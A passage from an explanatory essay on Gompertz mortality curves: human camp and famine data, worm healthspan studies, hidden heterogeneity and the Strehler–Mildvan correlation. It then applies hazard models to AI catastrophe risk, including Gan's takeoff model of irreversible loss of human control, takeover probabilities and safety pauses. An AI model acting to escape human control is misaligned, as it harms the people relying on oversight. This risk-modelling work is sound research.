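Sacher believed that the primary injury from radiation is permanent. If so, the mice would carry its effects for the rest of their lives, whereas the flies' diet loses most of its effect within two days of ending. Both treatments produce parallel lines, so we can't tell from parallel lines alone whether a treatment has to continue for the gap to persist.

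The parallel lines for Australians in Japanese captivity come from an internment camp at Tjimahi in Java. An interned doctor recorded deaths by age and month among more than 10,000 prisoners, all civilian men and boys aged 10 to 85. *Mortality Shocks and the Human Rate of Aging* (Zarulli, 2012) reanalysed the records with better estimates of how many people were at risk each month, and fitted the Gompertz law from age 30 upwards.

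| Group | α (95% interval) | β (95% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian male civilians, 1941 | 0.0023 (0.0020–0.0027) | 0.081 (0.078–0.084) | 8.6 years |
| Camp, 1944 | 0.0074 (0.0043–0.0112) | 0.073 (0.052–0.091) | 9.5 years |
| Camp, 1945 | 0.0159 (0.0083–0.0264) | 0.081 (0.057–0.103) | 8.5 years |

In 1945, α was almost seven times the civilian value, while β was nearly the same. However, the intervals for β in the camp are wide. The 1945 data are compatible with doubling times from about 6.7 to 12.1 years, so they rule out a large change in slope but not a moderate one.

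The monthly records provide further evidence. The death rate at a given age was about 20 times as high in May 1945, the worst month, as in September 1944, the best. Yet letting the slope vary from month to month did not significantly improve the fit. The counts are incomplete because the camp authorities at one point sent prisoners with dysentery to hospital camps elsewhere, and their deaths are missing from the records.

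The effect after release is less clear. Zarulli cites research showing that Australian veterans who had survived Japanese camps died at a higher rate than veterans who had not been prisoners. The difference was largest in the first years after the war. This resembles a withdrawal test in which the harm partly fades. But the frailest survivors may have died first and left a healthier group behind, which would also make the difference shrink.

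The Ukrainian famine of 1933 shows how such selection can imitate a slope change. Life expectancy at birth fell from 43.5 years in 1931 to 7.3 in 1933 for men, and from 47.9 to 10.9 for women. Death rates in the famine years rose above usual levels at most ages but converged with them in old age, as if the slope had fallen. Zarulli suspected hidden heterogeneity, or unobserved differences in risk within a group. If the famine killed the frailest people first, the survivors should have been unusually robust.

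To test for selection, Zarulli fitted a model to the pre-famine death rates of people aged 50 to 77 in 1927 and projected the rates forward to 1935–39. Those who survived the famine died at lower rates than projected, most clearly among women. This supports selection, although the model's estimates of how much frailty varied were not statistically significant.

### The human slope over time

The doubling time of mortality is nearly constant across national populations, with some exceptions. Jones (1955), in *A Special Consideration of the Aging Process, Disease, and Life Expectancy*, put the doubling time at about 8.5 years for men in later adult life, but found an apparent 7.0 years in the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Cyprus. Jones still held that the underlying rate was the same in all populations. The level of mortality differed so much between countries that men in one could have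 the death rate of men 10 to 20 years older in another.

Jones also noticed that people born in the same period stayed on their own mortality line throughout adult life, even while living alongside younger generations with lower death rates. He attributed this to childhood disease, which he thought set a person's later vulnerability. On this view, early life permanently affects the intercept. Flies that change their diet show almost no such effect, so an intercept shift may be far more durable in humans than in flies.

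In Patricio's analysis of people over 80, estimates of the slope, β, rise and fall from one birth cohort to the next and can move in the same direction for years. To separate a real trend from the effects of shocks, the model treats each cohort's slope as the previous cohort's slope plus a steady drift and a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a war can affect later estimates. The model also allows for occasional very large shocks and for hidden heterogeneity. If the pace of ageing were falling steadily, the drift would be negative.

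The estimated drift was close to zero for both sexes in all 12 countries. Starting at age 50, 60 or 70 gave the same conclusion. The baseline slope was about 0.102 for men and 0.107 for women, or doubling times of 6.8 and 6.5 years. The shocks were largest in countries that the world wars had severely disrupted, such as France, Italy and Japan.

The test can miss a slow trend because random shocks can also add up to a large change in one direction. A 0.5% fall in the slope per cohort would have been too small to detect in any of the countries, but it would lower the slope by 22% after 50 cohorts.

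The slope also varies between groups. In the United States, Japan and France, the estimates were clearly higher for women than for men. Patricio also notes that in 2014 Salinari and De Santis rejected the hypothesis that the slope is the same across countries, sexes and cohorts, although the differences they found were modest.

### What carries over between species

A treatment's effect on lifespan carries over between species much more reliably than its effects on α and β. Garratt and colleagues compared the effects of reduced mTOR signalling in yeast, nematodes, flies and mice, using 48 studies and more than 30,000 individuals. It lengthened median life by a similar amount in all four species. In mice, flies and yeast it did so mainly by lowering α, but in nematodes it strongly lowered β and did not change α. The difference between the sexes did not carry over either, since females benefited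 more than males in mice but not in flies.

Dietary restriction is just as inconsistent. It lowers α in flies, and Partridge reports the same for one form of it in nematodes. The pooled rodent experiments, however, suggest that it lowers β. Knowing only that a treatment lowered the intercept in flies therefore gives little basis for predicting its effect on the curve in mice.

The results are more consistent when conditions change for a whole population. Radiation in mice, internment in humans and the long improvement in human living conditions all changed the level of mortality by a large factor, with little detectable change in slope. These are only a handful of cases, and cold in flies is an exception. Cold-blooded animals may be a special case, since a mouse or a human keeps nearly the same body temperature in a cool room.

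Whether a benefit outlasts its treatment is the least certain point. The evidence from withdrawal tests comes mostly from flies, and in 2010 Partridge still considered it an open question whether treatments that lengthen life act as quickly in mammals. Large slope changes are easier to find in nematodes, but Zhang and Gems argue that biologists have misread what the slope means in these animals.

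## Why the two parameters may not mean what they seem to mean

A Gompertz curve describes the deaths of a group, but ageing happens to individuals. To see how the two are related, Zhang and Gems tracked individual roundworms and recorded when each one's health failed and when it died.

The worms were divided into 24 cohorts, one for each combination of three temperatures, four genetic strains, and the presence or absence of an antibiotic. Each cohort had 116 to 179 worms with health records. Three of the strains had a mutation that lengthens life by weakening the receptor for insulin-like signals. The antibiotic also lengthens life, because laboratory worms eat live bacteria that infect them in old age. Zhang and Gems compared 46 pairs of cohorts, such as the same strain at 15°C and at 25°C, and counted each comparison as a treatment. All but two lengthened average life.

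Every two or three days, the researchers touched each worm with a platinum wire to make it flee. A worm that crawled away in smooth waves counted as healthy, while one that moved clumsily or could not crawl counted as decrepit. If a treatment only slowed ageing, it should lengthen the healthy and decrepit periods by the same proportion.

Of the 27 treatments that significantly lowered β, 21 increased that share. Healthy life lengthened in 36 of the 46 treatments. Among those 36, α fell in 30, while β fell in 16 and rose in 12. Zhang and Gems conclude that α is the better guide to how fast worms age, and that β mostly reflects how much the decrepit period varies from worm to worm.

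The antibiotic results fit the traditional reading especially poorly. Infection comes largely from outside the worm, so preventing it should lower α and leave β unchanged. Instead, β fell in six of the 12 antibiotic treatments and rose in the other six. The effect of cold on β was also inconsistent. Cold lowered β in every strain when the worms also had the antibiotic, but without the antibiotic β stayed the same in normal worms and rose in the mutants.

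### How a longer tail flattens the curve

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Under the Gompertz law, β largely determines the spread of ages at death, while α has little effect on it. Zhang and Gems illustrate this with three curves, whose parameters (per day) give the following lifespans.

| Curve | α | β | Mean lifespan | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.002 | 0.2 | 20.4 days | 5.9 days |
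| α cut to a quarter | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 27.2 days | 6.2 days |
| β halved | 0.002 | 0.1 | 34.2 days | 11.3 days |

Cutting α delays nearly all the deaths by about a week. Halving β also delays them, but it delays the last deaths much more than the first. So anything that gives extra time mainly to the longest-lived members of a group tends to lower β, whatever they do with that time.

In many of the treatments, the worms were decrepit during the extra time they lived. Short-lived worms gained little time, while long-lived ones survived much longer after they had stopped moving normally. This spread deaths over many more days, so a smaller share of the surviving worms died on any late day. The treatments therefore lowered the hazard rate more at late ages than at early ones, which made the line on the logarithmic plot less steep. The slope can fall in this way even if no worm stays healthy longer.

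Zhang and Gems found this pattern in 15 of the 21 treatments that both lowered β and increased the decrepit share. They estimated that in 13 of those 15, changes in the decrepit period lowered β more than changes in the healthy period did. In the other six treatments, long-lived worms gained most of the extra healthy time as well as most of the extra decrepit time.

The study covers one species and one measure of health. Zhang and Gems acknowledge that any line between healthy and decrepit is somewhat arbitrary, and the choice of test may matter. They cite an earlier worm study that found the opposite, that long-lived worms were decrepit for a smaller share of their lives. That study recorded spontaneous movement automatically and used a drug that stops worms reproducing and also affects how they age. The 46 treatments reuse the same 24 cohorts, so they provide fewer than 46 independent results,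 and an odd result in one cohort would affect several comparisons.

### Hidden heterogeneity

Hidden heterogeneity may have made the slope seem to fall during the Ukrainian famine, and it can lower β in ordinary conditions too. The frail members of a group tend to die first, so the group's hazard rate rises more slowly than any individual member's.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give an example with two kinds of people. Frail people start with a hazard rate of 0.01 a year and robust people with 0.002. Both hazard rates grow with the same slope, a β of 0.04, and 80% of the population is frail at birth. Their formulas give these values:

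| Age | Frail hazard rate | Robust hazard rate | Frail share of survivors | Population hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 80% | 0.008 |
| 25 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 74% | 0.022 |
| 50 | 0.074 | 0.015 | 53% | 0.046 |
| 75 | 0.201 | 0.040 | 8% | 0.053 |

Between the ages of 50 and 75, each person's hazard rate rises by a factor of 2.7, but the population's rises by a factor of only 1.16. Over the whole 75 years, the population's average slope is about 0.025, so its hazard rate seems to double every 28 years, while each person's doubles every 17.

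Suppose a treatment makes all the frail people robust. The population then follows the robust column, and its hazard rate is lower at every age, but its slope rises from 0.025 to 0.04. On the traditional reading, the treatment lowered vulnerability and accelerated ageing, although nobody is ageing faster. An evaluator who gave credit only for a lower slope would rate this treatment poorly.

The same effect occurs when frailty varies continuously. Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, give each individual a fixed frailty z that multiplies a standard hazard rate. The population's hazard rate is then the standard one multiplied by the average frailty of the survivors, which falls as the frail die. If frailty at birth has a mean of one and follows a gamma distribution, a common bell-shaped or skewed curve, with variance σ², the result is

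population hazard rate = μ(x) × S(x)^(σ²)

where μ(x) is the hazard rate of an individual of average frailty and S(x) is the share of the population still alive. With a variance of 0.1, that individual's hazard rate is 35% higher than the population's by the time only 5% survive. With a variance of one, it is 20 times as high.

A slowly rising hazard rate may mean that everyone is ageing slowly, or that a varied group is ageing fast and losing its weakest members. It is impossible to tell which from deaths alone because, as Vaupel and Yashin point out, identical individuals could produce exactly the same survival curve as a mixed population.

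This problem can arise even in laboratory animals. Stroustrup notes that groups of genetically identical animals kept in the same conditions still contain subgroups that age in distinct ways. Zhang and Gems found direct evidence of this when they examined the dead worms from the cohorts without the antibiotic. Some had an infected throat, some had an infection only in the gut, and some had neither. β was consistently lower for a whole cohort than for its separate subgroups. If β measured the speed of ageing, each subgroup would be ageing faster than the cohort as a whole. However, the researchers could sort the worms only after death, so this does not show that the subgroups differed from the start.

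### De Grey's objection

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey used the same point to attack the slope as a criterion, in an argument reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey On Gompertz Slopes*. Merging two populations with the same slope but somewhat different intercepts produces a population with a lower slope than either, though nobody's ageing has changed. De Grey thought this was enough to "make a mockery" of treating the slope as the rate of ageing.

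De Grey argued that a treatment that lowers only α may slow ageing, contrary to the traditional reading, while also making individuals age at more similar rates. Slower ageing alone would spread deaths out and lower β, but greater uniformity would bring them closer together and raise β again. If these two effects on β cancelled out, only α would appear to change.

The merging example shows that a lower slope doesn't prove slower ageing, but the slope can still be useful. A researcher who can identify the two populations can fit a separate curve to each and recover the true slope. But researchers often don't know what the relevant groups are.

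A treatment can also create differences in response that were absent at the start. Zhang, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Strong inhibition of insulin/IGF-1 signaling in early-mid adulthood compresses morbidity*, engineered worms so that a plant hormone would make their cells destroy the insulin-like receptor, which let the researchers start treatment at any age. When treatment started at the beginning of adulthood, α fell sharply but β did not. The worms stayed healthy for much longer, and their decrepit period lengthened little or not at all.

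When the researchers started the treatment later, α fell less and β began to fall. By then some worms had aged more than others, and those that were still biologically young benefited most. The wider spread of lifespans remained when the researchers excluded worms that had died before the treatment began. The same treatment could therefore look like an intercept shift or a slope change, depending on when it started.

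This experiment also complicates the lesson from the flies, whose restricted diet lowered α only while they were on it. A brief treatment in early adulthood gave the worms the full benefit, a 189% increase in median lifespan.

### When the two parameters move in opposite directions

In 1960 Bernard Strehler and Albert Mildvan noticed that countries with a high α tended to have a low β. Biologists call this the Strehler–Mildvan correlation. *Evolutionary theory of ageing and the problem of correlated Gompertz parameters* (Burger and Missov, 2016) reports that researchers have found it independently in several groups of species.

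Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova later proposed a stricter version, the compensation law of mortality. It states that if we extend the mortality lines of different human populations, they all meet at one point. If the meeting point is at age B and the hazard rate there is M, then every population satisfies M = αe^(βB). Taking logarithms gives

ln α = ln M − Bβ

so a population with a lower α must have a higher β. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2023), in *Compensation Effect of Mortality as a Challenge to Life Extension*, tested this on 1,118 life tables from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They estimated B at 94.7 years.

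Suppose that a healthy population has a Gompertz slope (β) of 0.100, a less healthy one has a slope of 0.085, and their death rates meet just before age 95. The less healthy population then has 2.3 times the death rate of the healthy one at age 40, but only 1.25 times at age 80. The two populations therefore differ in both intercept and slope.

On the traditional reading, this law paradoxically implies that people in healthier countries start with less risk but age faster. Gavrilova and Gavrilov accept the steeper slope as a real obstacle to extending life, but they distinguish it from the underlying rate at which the body loses vital components, which they think may be the same in all populations. Hidden differences in frailty could also explain the steeper slope. In an unhealthy population, few frail people reach old age. As conditions improve, more of them do, so the death rate falls less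 among the old than among the young.

The convergence seems to conflict with the nearly constant slopes that Jones and Patricio found. One reason may be that Patricio followed people born in the same years, while Gavrilova and Gavrilov compared people of different ages alive in the same period. When each generation is healthier than the last, the second method gives a steeper slope, because the younger people are healthier than the older people were at their age.

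The law also has exceptions. Japanese women have an unusually low slope for their level of mortality. *The effect of disease burden on the speed of aging* reports that α and β fell together in Sardinian generations that had wide access to quinine, a malaria drug. *The Strehler-Mildvan correlation as a valuable tool for monitoring the long-term health* (Dolejs, 2025) uses data for Sweden, France and the Netherlands that begin as early as 1751. It reports that the correlation describes the long run well but can fail for short periods, such as during the First World War.

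### How fitting can create the correlation

An inverse relationship between α and β can also be an artefact of how researchers fit the curve. One cause is omitting γ, the constant that Makeham added for deaths unrelated to age. These deaths make up a larger share of the total among the young, so they raise the left end of the line more than the right. A researcher who ignores them will overestimate α and underestimate β. Gavrilov and Gavrilova showed that varying γ between 0 and 0.01 a year is enough to produce a false correlation close to the one Strehler and Mildvan had published. Strehler and Mildvan's correlation also implied that the lines meet at 68.5 years, which is less than the average lifespan in many countries.

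Random error can have the same effect. Golubev (2019) points out in *A 2D analysis of correlations between the parameters of the Gompertz–Makeham model* that many different pairs of α and β give the same average lifespan. The control curve for the worms has an α of 0.002 and a β of 0.2, but an α of 0.0045 and a β of 0.15 would also give a mean of just over 20 days. If the data are noisy, the fit can easily produce the wrong pair.

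The errors in α and β go in opposite directions because a fitted line tends to pivot around the middle of its data. If the data centre on age 60 and the estimate of β is too high by 0.005, the line at age zero will be too low by 60 × 0.005, or 0.3, which makes α about 26% too low. A group of populations with such errors will show a negative correlation between α and β even if their true parameters are unrelated.

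To reduce this problem, Gavrilova and Gavrilov measured age from 60 instead of from birth. In the OECD countries, the correlation between the two parameters weakened from −0.99 to −0.91. They concluded that noise accounted for about 15% of the variance and that the rest of the relationship was real. For all countries together, the correlation weakened from −0.97 to −0.81, so by the same calculation noise accounted for about 29%.

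If all the lines really do meet at age 95, the correlation between slope and intercept depends on which age counts as zero. Steeper lines have lower intercepts when age is measured from birth, but the correlation disappears when age is measured from 95, because every line then has the same intercept. An evaluator who plots AI failures against a quantity with no natural zero could therefore create or remove this correlation just by choosing a different starting point.

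Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025), in *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, checked the convergence without fitting any parameters, by calculating how much death rates vary between countries at each age, relative to their average. An earlier analysis of more detailed life tables had found that this variation was smallest at about age 96. The newer data covered more of the world but grouped ages into five-year intervals, so the estimates were less precise. They broadly matched the fitted estimates, which also put convergence in old age, although at only 75 to 90 years in several poorer regions, perhaps because records there are less reliable.

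### The correlation in worms

In *The Strehler-Mildvan mortality correlation arises from changes in the variability of ageing*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the correlation in worms whose health they had also recorded. They added six cohorts of another mutant strain to the 24 that Zhang and Gems had used, then compared every cohort with every other. In each of the 435 pairs, they treated the longer-lived cohort as if a treatment had extended its life.

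| Change in the longer-lived cohort | Pairs | Who gained healthy time |
|---|---|---|
| α lower, β higher | 101 | Mainly short-lived worms |
| α higher, β lower | 162 | Mainly long-lived worms |
| Both lower | 169 | Worms of all lifespans |

In 60% of the pairs, α and β moved in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues argue that this was not an artefact, because the Gompertz law fitted the cohorts well and the correlation grew stronger when they left out pairs without significant changes in both parameters. They also point out that no pair had a rise in both parameters. This evidence is weaker, because they arranged every pair so that lifespan increased, and raising both parameters would shorten it. This evidence also would not rule out the kind of error Golubev describes, in which α and β trade off while average lifespan stays the same.

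The health records are more convincing. When α fell and β rose, fewer worms died with an infected throat, the condition that killed them earliest, and more died with no infection. Worms that would have died young now lived about as long as the others. As in the two-group example where frail people became robust, the group became more uniform and its slope rose, with no sign that its members were ageing faster.

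The link between a low β and decrepitude is also weaker in the larger dataset. The decrepit share of life shrank in 72 of the 162 pairs in which β fell and α rose (44%), compared with 15 of the 101 pairs in which β rose and α fell (15%). A lower β often comes with a larger decrepit share, but it does not reliably indicate one.

Zhang and colleagues also reanalysed two sets of fly data and three of mouse data. As in the worms, a lower α with a higher β was mainly associated with longer healthy lives among short-lived animals, while the opposite change was usually associated with a longer decrepit period among long-lived ones. The datasets were small, with four to 14 cohorts each, and their measures of health varied from crawling and fertility to a frailty score. The results suggest that the pattern extends beyond worms, but they cannot show how general it is.

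### The case for the traditional reading

Defenders of the traditional reading can accept all of these measurements and still define ageing as the rise in the death rate. By that definition, a treatment that keeps decrepit worms alive for an extra 15 days has slowed the last part of ageing, and β still measures ageing, at least for the group as a whole. But β then doesn't show whether animals stay healthy for longer, which is one of the main reasons to want to slow ageing.

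Evidence from worms also suggests that ageing can slow down as a whole. *A universal transcriptomic signature of age reveals the temporal scaling* (Tarkhov, Alla and colleagues, 2019) measured gene activity at different ages in groups of worms with average adult lifespans from 17 to 160 days, and combined the activity of 71 genes into a single score of biological age. When each group's age was divided by its average lifespan, the groups' scores largely overlapped, as did their survival curves, and the correlation between score and age rose from 0.54 to 0.86.

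The changes in the long-lived strains' genes had also slowed, which is what stretching time would produce. Stretching time would lower both α and β. The slowing suggests that these strains were not simply spending more time decrepit. However, Tarkhov and colleagues pooled many worms in each sample, so their data cannot show how ageing varied between individuals. An average over survivors can also change because the frailest worms have died.

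The slope is a more reliable measure of ageing in comparisons between species. De Grey accepted that, across natural species, the doubling time of mortality is roughly a tenth of life expectancy. A few frail individuals are unlikely to explain the large difference in doubling time between mice and humans. But the intercept, α, also differs greatly. Zhang and Gems cite values at puberty of 0.03 for laboratory mice and 0.0002 for humans, and suggest that α may be the more direct sign of slower ageing in this comparison too.

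Researchers still use β as a rate of ageing. *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* does so for each cause of death, while warning that β's correlation with α can make real differences in ageing hard to identify. This use is reasonable if "rate of ageing" is shorthand for how steeply a population's death rate rises, but misleading if readers take it to mean how quickly each person declines.

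### From a population's curve to a mechanism

If the Gompertz law fits a population, the two parameters give the share that will survive to each age, whatever they mean biologically and whether or not the members are alike. The same parameters may not fit a population with a different mix of members. In the two-group example, the population's slope of 0.025 describes how its death rate rose on average. Applying that slope to one robust person would give a hazard rate of 0.013 at age 75, but the true rate is 0.040.

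A good fit also doesn't show which mechanism makes death rates rise with age. *A Tale of Two Pathways to Gompertz Mortality* (2026) compares two models, one based on the reliability of the body's parts and the other on a person's vitality, or capacity to stay alive. Both fit the same mortality data with the same growth parameter, an increase of 11.9% for each year of age. The plain Gompertz law, which fits those data less well, gives 10.2%.

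Researchers need evidence about individuals to attribute a change in the curve to a mechanism. The worm studies got it by recording each animal's health and its condition at death. Separate curves for frail and robust members can show whether a treatment changed the slope within either group or only the mix of survivors. The same problem can arise with AI systems. If the most failure-prone systems drop out first, the failure rate of the rest will rise more slowly even if none of them has become safer.

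## Capability in place of age: models of AI catastrophe

A biologist needs ages, deaths and a population to draw a mortality curve. None of these has an obvious counterpart in AI, and which counterparts we choose can determine whether an intervention appears to change the slope or the intercept.

### Choosing a clock

A trained AI model doesn't wear out as an animal does. If nothing around it changes, it should be as likely to fail at a given request in its second year of use as in its first. The risk rises because developers build more capable models and give them longer tasks, and because attackers find new ways around the safeguards. An analyst could therefore plot the risk against any of several variables in place of age.

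| Clock | The hazard rate is the chance of failure per | A lower slope means that risk grows more slowly as |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | month or year | time passes |
| Capability | unit gained on some index | models become more capable |
| Task length | minute or step of work | an agent works for longer |
| Training steps | step of further training | developers keep training a model |
| Attack effort | attempt, or unit of computing power | attackers try harder |

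We convert a hazard rate from one clock to another by multiplying it by the relative speed of the two clocks. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.02 per unit of capability and the most capable models gain half a unit a month, so that the hazard rate is 1% a month. If progress doubles in speed, the hazard rate rises to 2% a month, although each unit of capability is no more dangerous than before.

An intervention that permanently halves the hazard rate halves it whether the rate is measured per month or per unit of capability, as long as the intervention doesn't change how fast capability grows. The slope depends on which unit is used, so anyone who says that an intervention slows the growth of risk has to specify whether they mean growth per month or per unit of capability.

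### Where AI differs from a cohort of animals

Developers may replace a model after only a year or so, which means the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) ages rather than any single model. A replacement can be safer than its predecessor, so the hazard rate can fall suddenly.

Unlike death, a model failure such as giving harmful advice can happen thousands of times. For failures that recur, the cumulative hazard H is the expected number of failures, and if failures are independent, the probability of at least one is still 1 − e^(−H). Failure-prone systems also stay in the group unless someone withdraws them, so the selection that flattens animals' mortality curves may be weaker among models.

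A filter may block half of all attacks when a company installs it, then a smaller share each month as attackers learn to avoid it. An evaluator who measured it only at the start would mistake this fading benefit for an intercept shift.

The hardest difference to get around is that there is only one civilisation, so nobody can fit a curve to repeated losses of human control over AI as biologists can to the deaths of thousands of flies. Hidden heterogeneity then becomes uncertainty about which world we live in. Suppose someone thinks the hazard rate of catastrophe is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2% a year, an average of 1.1%. After 50 years without a catastrophe, they should give the higher rate a probability of only 29%, and their average falls by about a third, to 0.7%, even though the actual hazard rate has not changed.

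Researchers who study catastrophe therefore have to assume a hazard curve and work out its consequences. Failure rates have been measured for AI agents, but for failures much smaller than a catastrophe.

### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a "takeoff period" in which AI progress speeds up because AI does more of the research. The period starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 between these points. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard rate at time t is

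μ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model of capability F in use. Each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions, so the total danger grows with the time spent at each level.

The second term is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Each unit of capability gained carries a hazard of k(F), and multiplying this by the speed of progress, dF/dt, gives the hazard per month. If a lab halves its speed, the monthly step hazard halves but lasts twice as long, so the total step hazard is unchanged.

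S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for aligning models or testing them. Gan measures it by the protection it gives, so adding ln 2 to S halves both hazards. Taking logarithms shows how it moves the curve:

ln μ(t) = ln[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] − S

Suppose one discovery raises S by 0.69 and research then stops. The log hazard rate is 0.69 lower at every later date, so the discovery is an intercept shift with a hazard ratio of one half.

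Now suppose that research continues and adds m to S every month, so that S = mt. If the hazard rate without any safety knowledge would have been αe^(βt), it is now

μ(t) = αe^(βt) × e^(−mt) = αe^((β − m)t)

Ongoing research thus lowers the slope on the calendar clock from β to β − m. If the research later stops, the hazard grows at β again but from a lower level, as mortality does when the cooled flies are returned to warmth.

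On the capability clock, the same research has less effect as progress speeds up. A month of work adds m to S regardless of how much capability grows that month, so the knowledge gained per unit of capability is m divided by dF/dt. In Gan's scenario, progress is 28 times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. Steady research therefore lowers the slope on the capability clock by only one twenty-eighth as much at the end as at the start. An evaluator who measured the effect early and assumed it would hold for each later gain in capability would greatly overestimate the later effect.

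All of this depends on whether old knowledge protects new models. Gan also considers a version in which half of that knowledge loses its value over the takeoff period. A year of research at the start would then multiply the hazard rate by 0.36 at first and by 0.60 at the end of the period. Part of the benefit disappears and part remains, so the effect falls between a temporary cut and an intercept shift. Methods that exploit quirks of today's models would probably lose effectiveness in this way.

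### What the scenario assumes

Gan takes most of the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, so H is ln 4, or 1.386. Labs put half their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. State and step hazard are equal throughout. Gan's formulas give the following path.

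| Month | Capability | Hazard rate per month | Without safety knowledge | Hazard rate per unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.035 | 0.099 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 5.64 | 3.43 |

The hazard rate follows the Gompertz law exactly per unit of capability, with an α of 0.38 and a β of 2.2, but not over calendar time, because progress accelerates. It doubles about every five months during the first six months, and about every five weeks during the last six. A researcher who fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the hazard rate over the first year would badly underestimate the hazard in the final months, when most of the danger occurs. Gan chose the Gompertz form so that three quarters of the hazard would fall in the upper half of the capability range, so the model is not evidence that AI risk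 follows the law.

In this scenario, a one-off discovery at the start that halved every later hazard would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 50%. Doubling the monthly output of safety research would lower it to about 32%. The extra research would take eight months to reduce the hazard rate as much as the discovery would, but by month 18 it would have cut the rate to about a fifth of what it would have been with neither intervention.

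The rate of learning, m, is 0.086 a month, so a year of research at the usual level multiplies all later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.086), or 0.36. Gan derived m from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power held fixed, and solved for the m that gives 40%. The value of m therefore depends on a guess about the regime rather than on measurements of research.

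As Gan states, the numbers therefore describe a scenario and are not an estimate. The 75% is also high compared with other judgments. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the probability of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If all hazards were lower by the same factor, early research would still have an advantage. Gan (2026) finds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability from 75% to 51% in one version and from 25% to 14% in another.

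The model is more useful for showing what an evaluator would need to know. Crediting safety research with a lower slope requires measuring how much it reduces the hazard rate each month and how well the knowledge carries over to stronger models. Nobody has measured the monthly reduction in units of hazard.

### What a pause does

During a pause in capability research, dF/dt is zero and the step hazard stops. The state hazard continues, because the current models are still in use, but it falls as safety knowledge grows. At the start of Gan's scenario, a pause would immediately halve the hazard rate, from 0.47% to 0.24% a month.

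That immediate drop is a temporary cut, since the step hazard returns when development resumes. The knowledge gained during the pause produces an intercept shift. An evaluator who compared monthly hazard rates before and during the pause would mainly measure the temporary cut, even though almost all of the benefit here comes after the pause.

Another month of waiting is worthwhile if it prevents more hazard than it adds. A short pause prevents about mR per month, where R is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and adds w, the monthly state hazard while waiting. At the start, mR is 0.119 and w is 0.002. By month 15.9 the two are equal, because the current model has become dangerous to keep running and there is less hazard left to prevent. After that, a pause at the usual level of safety research would do harm.

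Suppose a 12-month pause begins at once and the lab later follows its original path. The remaining hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.493, and the wait adds 0.018. The total of 0.511 gives the 40% probability that Gan used to set m. The intercept after the pause depends heavily on what the lab does during it. If the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast and the probability falls to 15%. If it gives all its computing power to customers, knowledge grows half as fast and the probability is about 57%.

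In the basic scenario, starting at once is best, though timing matters less than one might expect. If later research is three times as productive and early knowledge loses half its value, the best time to begin is month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

A pause may also lead to a rush afterwards, because computing power keeps growing while the lab waits. Gan finds that a year's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, since the lab later spends less time with dangerous models. This result requires the step hazard to rise only in proportion to speed. If rapid jumps in capability are disproportionately dangerous, the rush could cancel the benefit.

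### When faster progress lowers the total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines how the speed of technological progress affects the probability that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. It distinguishes state risk, which comes from having a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing it.

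With state risk alone, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. The total is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

H = ∫ μ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

If progress doubles in speed, society spends half as long at each level, and H halves. The monthly hazard rate may rise faster than before, but the danger also ends sooner. Unless the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero quickly enough to keep H finite, a catastrophe is certain however fast progress is. Permanent stagnation is the clearest case, since any constant hazard rate above zero adds up without limit.

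An acceleration can lower the total risk even though it makes the curve steeper in calendar time, which is usually read as a worse result. An evaluator who looked only at the rising part of the curve would therefore rate the acceleration poorly.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by letting the hazard rate vary with the speed of progress, dA/dt, raised to a power, ζ. The total hazard from crossing a given range of technology is then proportional to (dA/dt)^(ζ − 1). Doubling the speed halves the total if ζ = 0, leaves it unchanged if ζ = 1, and doubles it if ζ = 2. Gan's state hazard corresponds to ζ = 0 and the step hazard to ζ = 1.

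When all the risk comes from developing technology, a permanent stop is the safest option because it avoids every later step of development. A slowdown or a temporary pause still takes society through all of those steps, so the value of a pause depends on what people learn while they wait.

Extra time has a much larger benefit in Gan's model because safety knowledge accumulates every month, regardless of capability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this assumption matters with an example in which dangerous technology can speed up but safety cannot. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A represents the dangerous technology and the denominator represents tools and policies that improve over time regardless of A. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and humanity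 has no chance of surviving.

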